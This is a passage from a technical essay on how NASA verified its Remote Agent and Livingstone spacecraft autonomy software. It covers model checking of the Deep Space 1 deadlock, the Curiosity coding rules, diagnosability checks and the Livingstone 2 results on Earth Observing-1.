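Remote Agent also worked within narrow limits. Deep Space 1 was cruising between planets, with no encounter or landing that required quick decisions. The team restricted the spacecraft to pointing its antenna at Earth, its camera at an asteroid or its engine in the thrust direction, always with the solar panels facing the Sun. Livingstone monitored some equipment that Remote Agent did not control, so that it could request an end to the experiment if a problem arose outside these limits.

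Conventional fault protection backed up Remote Agent throughout the flight. This made the risk acceptable, but it also meant that the flight did not show whether Remote Agent could have operated safely without that backup. The fault protection did not end the first run. The team stopped the program from the ground about nine hours after noticing that an expected command was missing. Remote Agent's parts sent regular signals to show that they were still running, but a program can keep sending those signals after its plan has stalled. The team was watching around the clock, with a list of expected actions and their approximate times. On a spacecraft with less frequent contact, the stall could have lasted much longer.

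Havelund and colleagues add that Remote Agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Its acceptance for this flight therefore covered only one week, with a cut-off in place. Bernard, who managed Remote Agent at JPL, similarly told the trade journalist McHale that NASA's leaders were not ready to give a program complete control of an expensive spacecraft. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, later called the flight a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

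## Could formal analysis have caught the deadlock?

Formal analysis would probably have caught the deadlock if anyone had applied it to the code that failed. In April and May 1997, a software engineering group at NASA Ames, separate from the Remote Agent team, analysed another part of the executive and found the same kind of error. The developers wrote the code that deadlocked in flight after that study ended. When the group looked at the new code in May 1999, it found the deadlock in a weekend.

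### How a model checker searches

The group used SPIN, a model checker that Bell Labs began developing in the early 1980s. The user writes a simplified version of the program, called the model, and states a property that the program should have. SPIN then explores every state the model can reach, looking for violations of the property. Holzmann (2014), in *Mars Code*, compares it to a malicious scheduler that keeps trying to run the tasks in an order that breaks the program. If SPIN finds such an order, it prints an error trace, which lists every step from the starting state to the failure and which engineers can replay as often as they like.

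An exhaustive search is feasible because many orderings pass through the same states. Two tasks of ten steps each can be ordered in 184,756 ways, but they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, because at any moment each task has completed between zero and ten steps. SPIN needs to explore what follows each combination only once. Variables increase the number of states, because two states are the same only if all their variables match. SPIN also uses partial-order reduction, which follows two steps in only one order if they cannot affect each other.

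The number of states still grows quickly with the number of tasks. Five tasks of ten steps each have about 161,000 combinations of positions, and ten such tasks have about 26 billion. A full search also needs a finite model, because a counter that can rise forever would make the search endless. Users therefore have to leave much of the real program out of the model.

The simplest properties are assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point in the program. For properties about the order of events, SPIN uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. One property in the 1997 study was:

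□(*property broken* → ◇ *tasks informed*)

The formula means that whenever a condition that some tasks rely on stops holding, those tasks are eventually notified. Watching a program for a limited time can never disprove this, since the notification might still arrive later. SPIN instead turns the negation of the property into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts only endless runs in which the tasks are never notified. Because the model is finite, any endless run must revisit a state, so SPIN can search for a run that the automaton accepts by looking for loops. If it finds no such run, the property holds for everything the model can do. However, the formula sets no deadline, so a notification that arrived three hours after the condition failed would still satisfy it.

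### The 1997 study

Havelund and colleagues studied the executive's core services, which worked like a small operating system for its tasks. One task might need the camera on while another tried to switch it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task had to lock the conditions it needed by entering them in a lock table. A database recorded the actual state of the spacecraft. A background task called a daemon slept until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If a task had locked "camera on" and the database showed the camera was now off, the daemon had to start a recovery and interrupt the task.

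The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model that covered operations on the lock table, with only a few tasks and conditions. Almost all of the effort went into writing the model, which took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. The checking took about one week more. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than about 20 seconds.

The group checked two properties: the formula above and a rule that every task must release its locks before it ends. Through this search, they found five errors. Three could leave tasks running after a condition they relied on had failed, one could leave a lock in place after its task had ended, and one only made the program run some code twice.

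The lock error was easy to overlook because the developers had already tried to prevent it. If the daemon interrupted a task, the task would still release its locks. But the developers had not protected the release itself, so a task interrupted during that step ended with the lock still in place. The developers told the group that they would probably not have found these errors without the study, and that it had revealed a major design flaw.

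### A missed event, step by step

One of the errors was in the daemon. The database or the lock table could change while the daemon was comparing them, so the developers gave each kind of event a counter that went up by one whenever the event occurred. The daemon stored the total of the two counters. Before going to sleep, it compared the current total with the stored one and checked again if they differed.

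Suppose four database events and three lock events have occurred, and the daemon has stored their total, 7. The camera then fails at the worst possible moment.

| Step | What happens | Database counter | Lock counter | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds them consistent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | It adds the counters, gets 7 and finds no new events, so its next instruction is to sleep | 4 | 3 | 7 |
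| 3 | Before it can sleep, another task gets the processor and records that the camera is off | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | The event sends a wake-up signal, which has no effect because the daemon is still awake | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | The daemon gets the processor back and goes to sleep | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The counters now add up to 8, but the daemon has already made its comparison and does not repeat it. It sleeps while the camera is off, and the task that needs the camera keeps running. The next change to the database or the table would wake the daemon, which would detect the problem. If no change comes, the task is never notified, and the program violates the formula.

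Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the sleep instruction in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. The camera event could then come only before the comparison or after the daemon had fallen asleep. In the first case the total of 8 would make the daemon repeat its loop, and in the second the signal would wake it.

### The same error in flight

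Remote Agent deadlocked in the part of the executive that ran plans, which was built on top of the core services. Two tasks there took turns, with the first waiting for event A and then signalling event B, and the second waiting for B and then signalling A. Like the daemon, the first task compared a stored count with the event's counter before it went to sleep, and again no critical section protected the gap between the check and the sleep.

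Suppose the first task has stored a count of 6 and the counter for event A is also at 6, so the task finds no new event. Before the first task goes to sleep, the second task signals event A, which raises the counter to 7, and then sleeps until event B. The first task then sleeps until the next event A. Only the second task can signal event A, and only the first can signal event B, so both sleep forever. The daemon, by contrast, could recover from a missed event because many other tasks might cause the next one.

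Ground tests could easily miss the deadlock, because the event had to arrive in the short gap between two instructions and testers could not control the scheduler. A model checker tries every ordering, including that one.

The 1997 group did not check the plan-running code because the faulty part did not exist yet and because the group's purpose was to evaluate model checking. It therefore had neither the assignment nor the staff to verify the whole executive. But the developers knew about the error in the daemon from the group's reports. If they had later searched the executive for other places where a task compared a counter and then went to sleep, they might have found the new error without building a model.

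### A weekend with Java PathFinder

On Tuesday, May 18, 1999, the group heard that something had gone wrong on Deep Space 1 and offered to help. On Friday morning, the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error, which the team had already located. The group knew only that the failure involved a handshake between a planner process and an executive process. They set themselves a deadline of Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return from mission control.

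Half of the group read through the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon they gave these to the other half and explained the data structures, but did not say where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning, the other half had built a small model in Java and found a deadlock with a model checker, the same one that had occurred in flight.

The group used Java PathFinder, a program they had spent eight months writing because hand translation had taken so long in the 1997 study. It converted Java into SPIN's modelling language but could not read Lisp, so the group still had to rewrite the suspicious code by hand. That took only about two hours because the fragment was small and the group had a specific question about it.

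The weekend was not a blind test of model checking, because the group knew there was an error to find. Members of both halves also recognised the pattern from the daemon, which narrowed the search considerably. The model checker then proved their suspicion right. The 1997 study is better evidence that the method can find errors nobody suspects, because the group wrote its model before choosing the properties to check.

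### What a model can hide

The 1997 group simplified the program informally and did not prove that the model preserved the program's errors. All the errors the group found in the model were also in the Lisp code, but it acknowledged that leaving out details might have removed others. Finding no errors in the model would therefore have been much weaker evidence about the real program than the errors it did find.

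The Java model had a similar weakness. The real event counters could rise without limit, so the group made them return to 0 after 2, which meant that three new events left a counter at the same value as none. Havelund and colleagues later applied a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". If that statement is true when a new event raises the counter, it becomes false. If the tool cannot determine a statement's new value, the model checker tries both.

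The resulting model includes every behavior of the original program and perhaps others. Checking it may therefore produce false alarms but should not miss a violation. The user still has to choose the statements, and a poor choice makes the model too coarse to prove anything useful.

Even a correct proof covers only the properties and assumptions that somebody wrote down. Cardoso and colleagues describe Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Engineers had formally verified it, but on the station its software could not distinguish a joint-sensor fault from high torque. The control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston. Outside spaceflight, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three systems whose implementations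 came with machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs could crash servers. The executive would therefore still have needed ground tests after formal analysis.

### Was it worth the cost?

The 1997 study took about 13 person-weeks, a little more than two full cycles of the planner's tests, and the planner team tested six releases. If checking the plan-running code had taken a similar effort, that would have been reasonable for a component on which every plan depended. Once a model exists, repeating the search takes seconds, though someone has to update the model whenever the relevant code changes.

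Remote Agent's developers reached a similar conclusion after the flight. They now thought it much better to check the reasoning engines' logic thoroughly with formal methods, especially in concurrent programs such as the executive, than to test the engines only indirectly. This would be expensive, but missions could share the cost because an engine stays the same over many of them. Nayak and colleagues wrote that a deadlock at "the worst possible time" was a strong reason for research on formal verification.

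The cost argument holds only if missions reuse the engine. By the time the developers reported on the flight, they had rewritten some of Remote Agent's engines in C or C++ and were rewriting the others. A check of the Lisp code would therefore have served just one mission. A check of the design might have stayed useful longer, since a missing critical section causes the same problem in any language. But Havelund and colleagues argue that the code always needs checking too, because it contains details that the design lacks, and any of them could cause a failure. They still consider checking the design worthwhile because it catches some errors earlier and more cheaply.

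### Formal tools against testing

NASA Ames later compared these methods in a controlled experiment, which Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. The software was the executive of K9, an experimental rover. The experimenters inserted errors into three successive versions and had participants look for them using one of four methods:

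- Conventional testing served as the control.
- Static analysis examined the code without running it, looking for faults such as uninitialised variables and numbers too large for their storage.
- Model checking used a newer version of Java PathFinder, which explored Java programs directly.
- Runtime analysis examined the record of a single run for signs of possible deadlocks, or for violations of a written rule.

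The rules could include deadlines, which the formula from 1997 lacked. For a plan with two drives, one rule was:

□(*end of drive 1* → ◇<sub>[0,10]</sub> *start of drive 2*)

This requires the second drive to start within ten seconds of the end of the first.

The study collected nearly 400 hours of data on people using the three advanced kinds of tool. Brat and colleagues concluded that such tools can outperform testing at finding concurrency errors, but warned that their results do not generalise. The inserted errors came from the developers' records of past bugs, which made them realistic but probably favoured testing, since developers had already found all of them once. The comparison was also uneven because the tools could not read the rover's C++ code. The static analysis group worked on a C translation of about 4,500 lines, while the Java version had about 7,300. Several of the experimenters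 had also helped to develop Java PathFinder.

Brat and colleagues also report an earlier contest in which two teams each built a badge reader to control access to a building. One team wrote a formal specification and generated its code from it, while the other followed a conventional process. In independent tests, the formal team's program passed 77 of 100 cases and the other team's passed 56%. Only the formal team noticed two errors that the organisers had planted in the requirements, but it failed to correct them. It would have scored 98% if it had. Neither program fully met the original requirements. Only one team used each method, so the difference in scores may be due as much to the people as to the method.

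### From Deep Impact to Curiosity

Some later missions used model checking on software they depended on. Deep Impact, which struck a comet in July 2005, had fault-protection software that monitored the spacecraft and coordinated its responses to failures. The University of Oregon's *UO Research Protects Space Vessel* describes how two of the university's researchers verified this software before the mission could proceed, working with Martin Feather of JPL, who had helped to build Remote Agent's plan checker. They checked the state machine from which the flight code was generated, which reduced the risk that the model and the program would differ. However, a search through such a detailed model can easily run out of memory or time.

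The Curiosity rover's mission used more code than all earlier Mars missions combined, and its software ran 120 tasks in parallel. If each task had ten steps, there would be about 10<sup>125</sup> combinations of positions, so JPL could not search the whole program. It used simpler methods on all of the code and model checking only on selected parts.

The simpler methods started with coding rules. JPL studied the software failures of earlier missions and adopted a rule only if it addressed a risk seen there and a tool could check compliance. The flight software had to follow at most 31 rules. One required every loop to have a repetition limit that a tool could verify in advance. Another required assertions to make up at least 2% of the code. These stayed active in flight, so that a failed assertion would by default put the spacecraft in a safe state. Assertions alone would not have caught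 Remote Agent's deadlock, because a task that is asleep never reaches its next assertion.

Four static analysis tools examined the code every night. Holzmann found surprisingly little overlap in their reports, which justified running all four. In 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012, the developers handled about 30,000 reports from tools and 10,000 comments from colleagues. About 84% of these led to changes in the code, and the rates for tools and people differed by less than 2%. The programmer responsible for the code rejected 12.3% of the reports and comments, but a third of those rejections were overruled in the final review.

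JPL applied SPIN to components where timing errors could do serious damage, including the file system and the program that chose which of the rover's two computers would take control. For the largest component, which managed data, engineers worked with its designer to reduce about 45,000 lines of C to a model of 1,600 lines. The model had one line for every 28 lines of code, compared with one for every six in the 1997 study, so it left out far more detail. SPIN still found subtle errors, which JPL corrected before launch. Engineers repeated the file-system check after every change to the code, and it often caught new mistakes.

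For smaller pieces of code, a tool called Modex could extract a model from C automatically. In 1997, preparing a model had taken weeks. NASA did not allow Holzmann to publish flight code, so he demonstrated Modex on a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks share. The algorithm came with a four-page proof of correctness. Researchers later spent months trying to confirm the proof with a theorem prover and discovered that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Modex and SPIN found a failure in about 12 seconds, of which the search itself took 0.02 seconds. In the error trace, one task pauses just before it finishes adding an item, and another task then takes the same item twice.

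Curiosity landed safely and achieved its main goal, but one successful mission cannot show how much each precaution contributed. The list of errors that the tools found before launch is better evidence. There is less public evidence for Perseverance. GrammaTech, which sells CodeSonar, one of the four analysis tools, congratulated JPL on the rover's landing and described the laboratory as a regular user, but that is little evidence of how many errors the tool found on that mission.

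### Newer tools

Cobra, a newer program by Holzmann, searches source code for patterns that break a rule. According to the documentation for the Space ROS robotics software, Cobra only splits the code into basic units such as names and symbols, and skips the slower full analysis of its grammar. This makes it fast enough for very large programs. A tool of this kind could in principle flag every place where a task compares a counter and then goes to sleep. An engineer would then check whether a critical section protects the comparison and the sleep.

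European engineers have integrated SPIN into TASTE, a set of tools for building space software. They chose it for its active community, plentiful training material, good performance and suitable licence, according to *Model Checking for Formal Verification of Space Systems*. Cardoso and colleagues describe other model checkers that run the program itself through all its possible behaviours, so they don't need a separate model. Researchers have used one of these to check software agents that controlled a simulated satellite, and later applied it to a simulated group of four spacecraft exploring asteroids.

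Engineers can also check temporal-logic rules against records of what a spacecraft did. Under one rule, based on logs from Curiosity, the rover must not send a command again until the first attempt is complete. Cardoso and colleagues report that a program took no more than a few minutes to check rules with time limits against logs of up to a million events. Such a check covers only the recorded run, whereas a model checker also covers other runs that could have happened.

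*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) repeats the exercise of May 1999 on a failure at Amazon's cloud service. Younas had no access to Amazon's code, so he built a simplified model from the company's public report and his own assumptions. Such a model can show how the failure could have happened, but cannot confirm that the real system failed in exactly that way.

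TraceFix, a system from Rutgers University's Sensing & Reasoning Lab, automates more of the process for groups of cooperating software agents. It generates rules for how the agents exchange messages and share resources, then passes them to a model checker. If the checker finds a failure, TraceFix uses the error trace to repair the rules, and it repeats this until the checker finds no more failures. The checks cover deadlock and locks that no agent will ever release, two kinds of error that also occurred in Remote Agent's executive.

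## How do you verify software that diagnoses faults from a model?

Livingstone, the diagnosis program in Remote Agent, can go wrong in three main ways. Its model of the spacecraft may contain errors, its reasoning engine may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct model, or the sensors may provide too little information to identify the fault. Researchers at NASA Ames and their partners developed a different check for each. An improved version, Livingstone 2, later ran for at least 143 days on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. Its mistakes there came from a fourth source, the timing of the messages it received.

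### How Livingstone reaches a diagnosis

A Livingstone model lists each component's normal and failed modes. A valve might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Each mode constrains the readings. For example, a closed valve means zero flow. The readings take only coarse values, because the engine reasons about statements that are either true or false. A command moves a component from one normal mode to another, while a failure can happen at any time.

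Each failed mode has a rank, a whole number that stands for its rough probability. Rank 3 means about 10<sup>−3</sup>, or one in a thousand. If two parts fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so the engine adds their ranks.

The engine uses the commands to predict the readings. As long as the predictions hold, it assumes everything works. When a reading contradicts a prediction, it searches for candidates, which are sets of failures consistent with all the commands and readings. It looks for those with the lowest total rank first.

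Suppose a closed valve feeds a pipe with one flow sensor. The valve has a probability of 1 in 1,000 of being stuck closed and 1 in 10,000 of being stuck open, and the sensor has a probability of 1 in 100 of being stuck at zero. The controller commands the valve to open. The model predicts flow, but the sensor reads zero, so the valve and the sensor cannot both be working. Four candidates fit:

| Candidate | Prior probability | Rank | Probability after the reading |
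|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at zero | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 2 | 91% |
| Valve stuck closed | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3 | 9% |
| Valve stuck closed and sensor stuck at zero | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5 | 0.1% |
| Valve stuck open and sensor stuck at zero | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 6 | 0.01% |

A valve stuck open with a working sensor is not in the table, because the sensor would show flow. The last column divides each prior probability by the sum of all four. Livingstone does not calculate these values and only ranks the candidates.

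Real models are much larger. A model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle, had 535 components, which makes 142,845 possible pairs of failed components even if each can fail in only one way. The engine therefore uses each contradiction to narrow the search. In the example, it can ignore every candidate in which both the valve and the sensor work. Engineers also keep the engine fast by limiting how many candidates it may consider, so it can stop before it reaches the true explanation.

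### Is the model right?

A model has to describe the real equipment correctly and be internally consistent. A computer can check the model's consistency thoroughly. *From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, describes how they did this with SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. SPIN, which the Ames group had used on Remote Agent's executive, visits states one at a time, while SMV represents a set of states by a logical condition they share, such as "the valve is closed", and can process the whole set in one operation.

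This suits Livingstone models, which are very broad but shallow. Any component may fail or receive a command at any step, so each state can lead to a huge number of others. But the models rarely require events to happen in a particular order, so few steps separate any state from the start. In a model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere, no state was more than three steps from the start.

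The Ames group had written the executive's model for SPIN by hand, but Livingstone's models were already simple and formal enough for a program to translate them directly into SMV's language. Pecheur and Simmons wrote this translator in about 4,000 lines of Lisp. It also translated the properties to check, which developers could write in a style close to Livingstone's own. One example was:

AG(¬*broken* → EF(*flow* = *high*))

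AG means "in every state the system can reach", and EF means "some sequence of events leads to". The formula therefore requires that high flow remain possible as long as nothing has broken.

The translator came with ready-made checks for common mistakes. The consistency check searches for states in which conflicting rules apply. Suppose one rule opens a valve on command and another closes it when pressure is low. If the command arrives while pressure is low, the model requires the valve to be both open and closed. The completeness check searches for states in which no rule applies. Another check confirms that the system can reach every mode. Searching for deadlocks would be pointless because components in these models can fail at any moment, so there is always a possible next step.

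The translator found several bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which the team had already tested extensively. Pecheur and Simmons call the bugs minor. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of the propellant plant. Pecheur reports in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* that SMV checked a version of that model with 10<sup>17</sup> states in under a minute, and that an improved SMV later checked one with about 10<sup>55</sup> states in minutes. The translator was supposed to spare engineers from learning SMV, but the developer who ran the checks at Kennedy still faced a steep learning curve.

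None of these checks compares the model with the real equipment. If a real valve can jam half open and the model has no such mode, the model can pass every check and still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can add properties they know to be true of the hardware, such as the flow into a junction equaling the flow out of it, but only at the model's coarse level of detail.

### Is the engine right?

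Pecheur and Simmons did not check the diagnosis engine. They argued, as Remote Agent's developers had before the deadlock, that users could rely on an engine that stays the same between applications, much as C programmers trust their compiler. But even an engine without bugs can miss the correct diagnosis if its search limits are too tight.

*Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* (Lindsey and Pecheur) describes a tool that tests the real diagnosis engine on many combinations of commands and faults. An engineer writes a script that defines the possible events. For example, a script might contain three commands in a fixed order and one of three faults. The fault can occur before the first command, between any two commands or after the last, so each fault has four possible positions and the script produces 12 runs.

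At each step, PathFinder takes the next event from the script and applies it to a simulator. If the event is a command, PathFinder also passes it to the diagnosis engine, but it does not pass on faults. It then gives the engine the simulator's new readings and compares the resulting candidate diagnoses with the injected faults. At the end of a run, it returns to a saved state and tries a different branch. Remote Agent's testers had to run each scenario from the beginning.

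The simulator is normally a second copy of Livingstone that uses the same model. The model is correct by definition in such a test, so a wrong diagnosis must come from the engine, its search settings or a lack of information from the sensors. However, the test cannot reveal errors in the model, which Lindsey and Pecheur consider a main source of problems in practice. A more realistic simulator could reveal some of these errors, but it would probably be slower and might not be able to return to saved states.

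### What PathFinder found in the X-34 model

Lindsey and Pecheur tried PathFinder on the X-34 propulsion model. Their estimates of how many states the model can have range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>55</sup>, so they could explore only a tiny fraction of them. They used two sets of scenarios. The smaller came from the X-34 diagnosis team's tests and contained 29 failures and one normal run. The larger was a shortened version of a script that PathFinder had generated automatically.

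They also used two definitions of an error. Under the strict one, the engine made an error if none of its candidate diagnoses matched the injected faults exactly. Under the lenient one, a candidate could miss some of the injected faults, and the engine made an error only if every candidate included a fault that had not been injected.

| Scenarios | States tested | Errors under the strict definition | Of these, cases where the engine did report a fault | Errors under the lenient definition |
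|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own tests | 89 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| Generated set | 10,216 | 9,621 | 137 | 5 |

Under the strict definition, 94% of the generated states had errors, but nearly all of these errors were harmless. A stuck valve has no visible effect until somebody tries to move it, and until then Livingstone correctly finds nothing unusual in the readings. The lenient definition removed these cases and left five errors, few enough for specialists to examine. However, "no fault" always counts as an acceptable answer under that definition, so it cannot show whether Livingstone overlooks dangerous faults.

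One of the five errors involved a valve that supplied helium to a propellant tank and stuck open when commanded to close. Livingstone returned five candidate diagnoses, none of which was a valve stuck open. Four were failures of the sensor that reported the valve's position, differing only in when the sensor had failed, and the fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. Specialists solved the problem by adjusting the model's ranks, which estimate how likely each failure is, so the engine had probably been working as designed but with poor estimates.

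PathFinder also found a bug in Livingstone itself. In a test with two faults, PathFinder reported one list of candidates, but replaying the same events from the beginning gave a different list. Livingstone had not restored all its internal data when it returned to a saved state. Its developers fixed this in a new release. PathFinder relied on restoring saved states, so the bug may have mattered more for testing than for flight, but it still weakens the comparison with a trusted compiler.

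The order of the search greatly affected how quickly PathFinder found an error. PathFinder needed more than three hours to cover all 10,216 states. When it followed each run to the end before trying another, it found the first of the five errors after 8,648 states and almost three hours. When it tried all the short runs first, it found an error after 154 states, in less than four minutes.

### Can the sensors reveal the fault?

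Even a perfect diagnosis engine with a perfect model cannot distinguish two faults that produce the same readings. In the earlier example, a stuck valve and a stuck sensor both give a reading of zero, however often the controller repeats its command. Livingstone can only report that the sensor is more likely to have failed.

In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada turned this into a precise test. An engineer first names two conditions that the software has to tell apart, such as "valve stuck closed" and "no fault". A critical pair is two possible histories with identical commands and readings, one ending in the first condition and the other in the second. Cimatti and colleagues proved that the conditions are diagnosable, meaning that an ideal diagnosis program can always tell them apart, exactly when no critical pair exists.

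To search for critical pairs, they join two copies of the model into a twin. Both copies receive the same commands, and an added constraint forces their readings to be equal, but their hidden modes may differ. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be the two conditions, and let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be the states of the two copies. A model checker then looks for a run that satisfies:

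◇(*c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ *c*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

If at some moment in a run the first copy is in condition *c*<sub>1</sub> while the second is in condition *c*<sub>2</sub>, that run is a critical pair. The engineer can see from it which two situations look alike.

In the valve example, the checker would first find a pair in which the controller never opens the valve. The valve is stuck closed in one copy and healthy but closed in the other, and both sensors read zero. This fault does no harm until somebody needs the valve to open, so the engineer can restrict the search to histories in which the controller has commanded it to open. Cimatti and colleagues call such restrictions the context. The restriction rules out the pair, because a healthy valve would open and a healthy sensor would show flow.

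The engineer might next ask whether the software can distinguish a stuck valve from a stuck sensor. The checker finds another pair, and no choice of commands removes it, so the spacecraft needs a second sensor, such as a switch that reports the valve's position. With the switch, the two faults give different readings as long as only one part fails. If two parts may fail at once, a stuck valve looks the same as a working valve whose two sensors are both broken. The answer depends on how many simultaneous faults the engineer allows. The method does not account for how likely each fault is.

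Diagnosability therefore depends on the spacecraft's design as much as on its software. It is easiest to address before the hardware is built, while engineers can still add a sensor.

For the X-34 model, the twin had about 600 variables after simplification. Model checkers that store sets of states in the same way as the original SMV found no solution in 24 hours. NuSMV, a newer version, could instead use a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, and it solved every problem in less than two seconds. While refining one of the properties for this check on the sensors, Cimatti and colleagues noticed unexpected behaviour and traced it to a statement missing from the model, even though the X-34 team had tested the model repeatedly.

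### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

Livingstone 2 was a new version of Livingstone, written in C++, that could track several explanations at once and revise them as evidence arrived. In September 2004, engineers uploaded it to Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, where it worked with a planner that had first run on board a year earlier. Its model covered two cameras, the Advanced Land Imager and Hyperion, and the recorder that stored their images. The team left out attitude control and the power supply, partly because these change continuously and the engine could handle only discrete values.

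The real satellite also needed time to respond to commands. While a camera cover is opening, for example, its sensors may report neither "open" nor "closed". Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that the team added temporary modes such as "opening", which placed no constraints on the readings. The engine could still diagnose other components during this time. When a timer ran out, the component entered its final mode and the engine began checking its readings again.

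The team prepared 17 scenarios, two without faults and 15 with one fault each. To simulate a fault, engineers changed only the necessary readings in an otherwise normal imaging session. Hayden, Sweet and Christa, in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, list the diagnoses from the last ground tests before flight:

| Simulated fault | Number of scenarios | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
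| Imager's data gate stuck off | 1 | None |
| Imager's data gate stuck on | 1 | Data gate |
| Power to the imager's cover stuck on or off | 2 | Power supply, or its sensor |
| Power sensor failed | 1 | Power sensor |
| Imager's cover stuck closed | 1 | Cover stuck closed, or cover stuck partway and one position sensor failed |
| Imager's cover stuck open | 1 | Cover, or both position sensors |
| Imager's cover stuck partway | 1 | Cover, or one position sensor |
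| One of the imager's position sensors failed | 2 | That sensor |
| Hyperion's cover stuck open or closed | 2 | Cover, or its sensor |
| Hyperion's cover sensor failed | 1 | Sensor, or cover |
| Error in Hyperion's electronics | 1 | Electronics |
| Recorder failed to record | 1 | Recorder's software |

A diagnosis counted as correct if it included the simulated fault and every other candidate also fitted the readings. By this standard, 16 of the 17 scenarios succeeded on the ground. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, reports the same score in orbit. Livingstone 2 detected 14 faults in the ground tests, but for eight of them it could not determine whether a sensor had failed. Most of this ambiguity arose because the satellite had too few sensors to distinguish the possibilities.

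Sometimes a later sensor reading narrowed the diagnosis. In one scenario, the sensor that detects when the imager's cover is fully open had failed. Livingstone 2 first listed two candidates, a broken sensor and a cover stuck partway. When the satellite closed the cover at the end of the session, a second sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have moved, so Livingstone 2 dropped that candidate and kept the broken sensor, which was the correct diagnosis.

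### What went wrong in orbit

Livingstone 2 missed the fault in which the data gate was stuck off. The satellite commanded the gate on and then off before the reading for the first command arrived. By the time a reading came, "off" was the expected value. The engine treats every component as working until a reading contradicts this, so it reported no fault. The team had seen the same failure in ground tests and predicted it would happen in flight.

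After the scenarios, Livingstone 2 monitored normal operations. The longest run lasted 55 days, and the satellite averaged about 15 imaging sessions a day. None of the modelled components failed during the 143 days, so the flight provided no evidence of how Livingstone 2 would diagnose a real fault.

Livingstone 2 raised false alarms twice. The first time was in December 2004, when an imaging session began before a transmission to the ground had finished. That version of the software gave Livingstone 2 the readings affected by the transmission but not the commands that had started it, so the changes looked like faults. The second time was at the end of the 55-day run, when the processor was fully loaded. A message about a command to switch on power to the imager's cover arrived about 0.3 seconds after the reading that showed its effect, so the power appeared to have come on by itself. Hayden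 and colleagues describe this false alarm in their results but state in their conclusion that the 55-day run had none.

In all three cases, the engine drew a reasonable conclusion from messages that were late, missing or in the wrong order. The lost message had misled the original Livingstone in a similar way during Remote Agent's second run in 1999. Nelson and Pecheur's *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle* treats correct integration with the rest of the spacecraft as a requirement separate from a correct model, a correct engine and diagnosability, and acknowledges that PathFinder gives only limited assurance of integration. PathFinder's standard cycle delivers each command before the readings that result from it, so it would not have produced the second false alarm. Integration had the weakest tools of the four requirements, and integration problems caused all the errors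 that the team reported from orbit.

### Why missions kept rule-based protection

Livingstone 2 only reported its diagnoses, and rules continued to protect the satellite. Most rules checked a single reading. For example, if the battery's charge fell below 85%, a rule sent a warning. If it fell below 70%, the same rule switched off equipment and put the satellite into a safe state. A rule acted only after a reading was outside its limit three times in a row.

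Such rules are easy to write and inspect, and operators can turn them off one at a time. One rule triggered a response if the satellite began to turn towards the Sun with its camera covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn is safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators could disable the rule for that manoeuvre and re-enable it afterwards.

The rules also had weaknesses that a model avoids. A single power failure could set off many of them at once without revealing the cause. They could not detect a broken sensor, and nothing checked that they were consistent. The power system had a second set of rules as a backup. If the battery's voltage dropped too far, one of these changed the recorded charge to 50% to trigger the main rule in case it had not reacted. An engineer who edited the main rule without knowing about this link could have disabled the backup.

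Hayden and colleagues argue that a single model would scale better to complex spacecraft, because engineers describe each component separately and the engine computes the interactions. They note that Earth Observing-1 flew with fewer rules than its engineers wanted because writing more would have cost too much. But they had not tested their claim on a very large model. Building one is also expensive, since engineers must first learn how every component behaves when it works and when it fails.

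The Earth Observing-1 results suggest several reasons why rules remained attractive:

- Livingstone 2 waited between 8 and 40 seconds for readings, partly because the processor was so slow. Some faults need a response within milliseconds.
- Its model left out the power and attitude systems, where a fault can quickly endanger the whole spacecraft.
- It had no way to represent how serious a fault was or how soon it would do damage. A battery rule includes its own response.
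- The satellite had few backup components, so a precise diagnosis would often have led to the same action as a simple alarm.

The last of these probably matters most. On a spacecraft with few spares, the safest response to many faults is to enter safe mode and let engineers on the ground find the cause. Onboard diagnosis is more useful when the spacecraft has several ways to continue and no time to wait for instructions from Earth.

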